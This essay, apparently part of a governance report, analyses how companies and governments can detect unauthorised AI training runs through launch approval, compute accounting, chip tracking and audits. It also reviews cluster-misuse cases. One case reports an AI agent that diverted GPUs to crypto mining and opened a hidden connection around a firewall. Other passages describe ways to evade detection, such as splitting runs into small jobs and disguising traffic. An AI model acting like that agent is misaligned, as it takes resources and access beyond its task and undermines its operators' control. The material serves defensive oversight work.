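A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.4 million chip-hours at the chips' 8-bit peak speed. If verified records account for at least 81% of the month's chip-hours, too few remain for such a run. The company has to carry unexplained hours forward, though, because if 5% of each month's hours went unexplained, the total would pass 1.4 million in the fourth month.

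The method doesn't work for small jobs. The Tülu fine-tuning stage of about 5 × 10^20 FLOP would need only 70 chip-hours at peak speed, a thousandth of 1% of the month's chip-hours, and no company can account for its chip time that precisely. Investigators looking for secret fine-tuning would do better to check which jobs read the weights of the company's best models.

The register could contain false entries, such as a secret run labelled as routine tests. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking it by rerunning some of the declared work, or by classifying jobs from measurements such as power consumption. They expect classification to be difficult against a government trying to hide a run, and rerunning requires a data centre that both countries trust. Both checks are easier for a company investigating its own staff.

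### Four cases of unauthorised mining

Some well-documented cases of research cluster misuse involve cryptocurrency mining. Miners run an enormous number of calculations in the hope of earning new coins, so free use of somebody else's supercomputer is attractive to them.

In February 2014, Harvard University permanently banned a member of the university from its research computers for mining Dogecoin on its Odyssey cluster. insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014) reports that the cluster had 14,000 processor cores. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes an internal email saying the operation used "significant resources" to take part in a mining contest. Harvard did not name the person or say how long the mining lasted. A researcher who invested in Dogecoin guessed that several days of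 mining could have earned hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars. Softpedia's *The individual behind the mining operation has been banned from research facilities* reports that staff found the operation while investigating "unexpected behavior" on the cluster and had not been inspecting users' code.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for supercomputers at American universities, had a more expensive case. In its March 2014 report to Congress, the NSF Office of Inspector General described a researcher who used more than $150,000 worth of computing at two universities to mine bitcoins then worth $8,000 to $10,000. He claimed to be testing the computers.

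The office's *Closeout Memorandum* describes how the centres caught him. One weekend, staff at one centre noticed that his account had an open connection to a site abroad. They cut the connection and considered whether somebody had stolen his login. He told them the processes were part of his research, but they found that he was mining. They then alerted the other NSF centres, and one found more mining under his account. His home institution searched its own machines and found that he had been mining Litecoin there too. The memorandum does not state how long he had been mining.

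The researcher had an authorised account, and investigators found too little evidence of unauthorised access to prosecute him. He eventually accepted a voluntary exclusion and community service. A later auction of the bitcoins returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018). That was more than five times the cost of the computing, because the price of bitcoin had soared by then.

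In February 2018, news broke that Russia had arrested scientists at its nuclear weapons centre in Sarov. Fortune (2018), citing the BBC, reported that the centre's supercomputer was supposed to stay offline, and that connecting it to the internet alerted the security department. Courts convicted three employees in 2019. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019), they had mined bitcoin from May to September 2017, mostly at night on unused computers, and caused $17,700 in damage. One of them, Andrei Rybkin, was sentenced to three years and three months in prison.

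The latest case involved ROME, an AI agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team trained with RL. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning, including traffic that looked like mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs, the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

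The agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining cryptocurrency. It had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's limits on incoming traffic. None of its tasks called for either action. The paper does not report how much GPU time was lost or how long the mining lasted. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team tightened the agent's restrictions afterwards.

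A launch-time check would probably have done little in the ROME case, because the training jobs were legitimate and the mining began inside them. Simple accounting might also have failed to detect it, because the scheduler had assigned the GPUs to a real job and a GPU that is mining looks busy. To detect the mining, the company would have had to compare the chips' activity with the job's progress. For example, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, a 4,000-GPU pretraining run should complete about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP of training a day. If only 1.1 × 10^23 is logged, a fifth of the work is missing, though faulty hardware could also explain that.

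All four cases involve miners who were caught, and in at least three of them the first clue was a network connection. Secret training would be harder to catch this way, because miners normally have to contact the outside world to collect their coins, while a training job can read its data and save its weights without leaving the company's network. The Sarov case also weakens the argument that colleagues would notice a big secret job, since nobody is waiting to use machines that sit idle at night.

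### How much training fits into the delay

The compute that an unapproved run can use before the company stops it is:

chips × speed × (time until the next review + time to investigate + time to stop the job)

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, then 10,000 chips reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 100,000 chips in just under three days. The next table gives the worst case, in which the run starts just after a review. Its figures are for monthly and daily reviews that lead to an immediate stop, and for live review that takes ten minutes to detect and stop the run.

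| Chips in the secret run | FLOP before a monthly review | FLOP before a daily review | FLOP under live review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

If a run starts at a random time, its chance of finishing before the next review is one minus the ratio of its length to the interval between reviews. With monthly reviews, a 10^25 FLOP run has about a 4% chance on 10,000 chips and a 90% chance on 100,000. Monthly accounting was a tolerable safeguard when the largest clusters had 10,000 chips, but it is a poor one for a developer with 100,000.

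Daily review would catch either run before it reached the threshold. But the Tülu fine-tuning job would take about five and a half hours on 64 chips, so it would have a 77% chance of finishing before the next daily review. Only live review has a good chance of stopping such a job, and it would have to pick out a job using 64 chips among thousands.

Ten minutes is also optimistic if people have to make the decision. OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop their research model on 20 September 2026, and the 64-chip job would be nearly half finished in that time.

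### What each control gets wrong

The case for blocking is that training can't be undone, whereas a job refused at launch leaves nothing to clean up. A company that discovers a secret run after it finishes can delete the weights it finds, but the insider who started the run may have already copied them elsewhere or used the model to hack something. If the run altered a model that other teams have since built on, the company also has to trace all of their models.

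Accounting afterwards is a better way to detect how people use an approval. A launch-time check relies on the manifest, so a researcher who calls a job "routine evaluation" may get it through. The chips' activity and the files the job reads are harder to disguise for six weeks. Accounting can also deter people who expect the company to catch them, such as a junior researcher with a career to lose. It is less likely to deter a foreign agent who plans to leave the country before the monthly review, or a chief executive who expects to control the investigation.

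Mistakes are also more disruptive at launch than in accounting afterwards. If a company runs 2,000 jobs a week and its launch-time check wrongly refuses 1% of them, the teams behind those 20 jobs have to stop and argue for them. If accounting wrongly flags 1%, the security team investigates 20 records while the work continues. People who keep losing days to wrongful refusals will ask for exemptions, often with good reason.

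The best-known evidence on the drawbacks of approval requirements comes from ordinary software companies. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google research programme, surveys people who build and run software. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, by Nicole Forsgren and colleagues, found that respondents whose organisations require an outside committee or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. This group releases changes rarely and recovers slowly from failures. The report found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

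This result is fairly strong evidence against the view that approvals impose little burden and are obviously useful. But DORA asked people about their own organisations at a single point in time, and it recruited them partly by having respondents pass the survey on. Such a survey can't show that approvals caused the poor performance, because a company with frequent outages may create an approval committee in response to them.

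The failures in DORA's survey were mostly honest mistakes, such as an update that broke a website and needed a quick repair. The survey did not test whether a committee would stop a dishonest engineer. Software teams may also release changes several times a day, while AI developers launch few runs on thousands of chips. DORA recommends review by a colleague, backed by automated tests, over approval by an outside committee. Its findings are a good reason to keep committees away from everyday experiments, but they are much weaker evidence on whether five people should sign off on a six-week run.

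### Training spread over many small sites

Both controls become harder to apply when someone splits a run into pieces that look unrelated. Training normally requires very fast connections because the chips exchange updates after every step. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites average their changes and continue. According to Rahman, this works over an internet connection of 100 megabits per second, which is thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

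Rahman simulated a developer who hides from a government by keeping every site at or below the power of 16 H100s. With 34 sites of 16 chips each, the developer could reach 10^25 FLOP in about two years, using $31 million of hardware. Matching the compute of Llama 3.1 405B would take 625 sites and $441 million.

Little experimental evidence supports the simulation at this scale. Rahman fitted its main efficiency estimates to experiments on models of up to 16 billion parameters with at most 16 copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The resulting models would also be worse than expected for their compute, because small sites lack the memory for large models. Rahman estimates that the 34-site model would match one trained efficiently in one place with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

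An employee could try something similar with 34 small jobs spread over several clusters and cloud accounts. A rule that requires approval above 512 GPUs would let each 16-GPU job through, though together they would occupy 544 GPUs. Distributing a run also wastes much of its compute. In Rahman's 34-site example, only 37% of the training compute is effective after these losses. Splitting the run therefore makes it easier to get past a launch-time check but uses more chip-hours, which accounting can reveal if the company adds up usage across all its clusters and accounts.

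Network monitoring would be less reliable. Rahman estimates that each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, and says the developer could encrypt the traffic and vary its timing to disguise it. A company has one advantage over a government here, because it controls its own network and can block connections between unrelated projects.

Rahman considers chip tracking one of the best countermeasures. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that governments also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI expects that a hidden frontier-scale run would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any technician could report the operation.

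Within a company, chip tracking would begin with a physical count, because accelerators that someone has carried out of the building or secretly left off the inventory after a delivery do not appear in the scheduler's records. Chips that can prove their rough location would help. Servers at known places would send a chip a challenge that only it can answer, and the reply time would limit how far away it could be.

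### Runs that auditors never hear about

An outside auditor can examine every run a developer declares and still miss an undeclared one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see a company's compute allocation, training processes and governance records, and to interview its staff. An auditor with that access could compare the declared runs with the cloud bills and ask about any chip-hours those runs don't account for.

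Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that the third and fourth are not yet feasible. A clean audit today is therefore weak evidence that the chief executive has no secret training run. It is better evidence that a junior employee has none, because management would want the auditor to find a junior employee's secret run.

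Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want automated monitoring between deeper assessments. On 100,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP could start and finish between two weekly audits.

### Using both controls

A developer could use both methods. It could block large jobs and jobs that load its most capable models until people approve them, and let everything else start at once under live accounting. Most researchers would then never wait for approval, which the DORA findings roughly support.

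Accounting can also compare actual use with the launch-time check's records, which give each admitted job's declared owner, size and time limit. A program could check every minute or so whether each busy chip belongs to an admitted job and whether each job is staying within its manifest. If a busy chip belongs to no admitted job, someone has bypassed the scheduler. Accounting can therefore test whether the launch-time check is always invoked, as Anderson requires, which the check cannot do for itself.

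The response should depend on how clear the evidence is. If chips are busy when no job is assigned to them, cutting the machines off automatically could be justified, since little is lost if this only stops a technician's forgotten test. When an approved job behaves oddly, a person should investigate, preferably without relying on the owner's explanation, because the owner may have an innocent-sounding one ready, as the NSF researcher did.

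If the launch-time check misses 10% of attempts at secret training, live accounting misses 20%, and the two fail independently, only 2% of attempts get past both. But an administrator who can edit the admission rules and switch off the counters can defeat both controls with one login. The accounting records should therefore go to a separate team, in storage that the cluster's administrators cannot edit, and the cloud provider should send its bills directly to that team. To guard against misuse by executives, the team would also need to report unexplained chip-hours to the board without asking the chief executive first.
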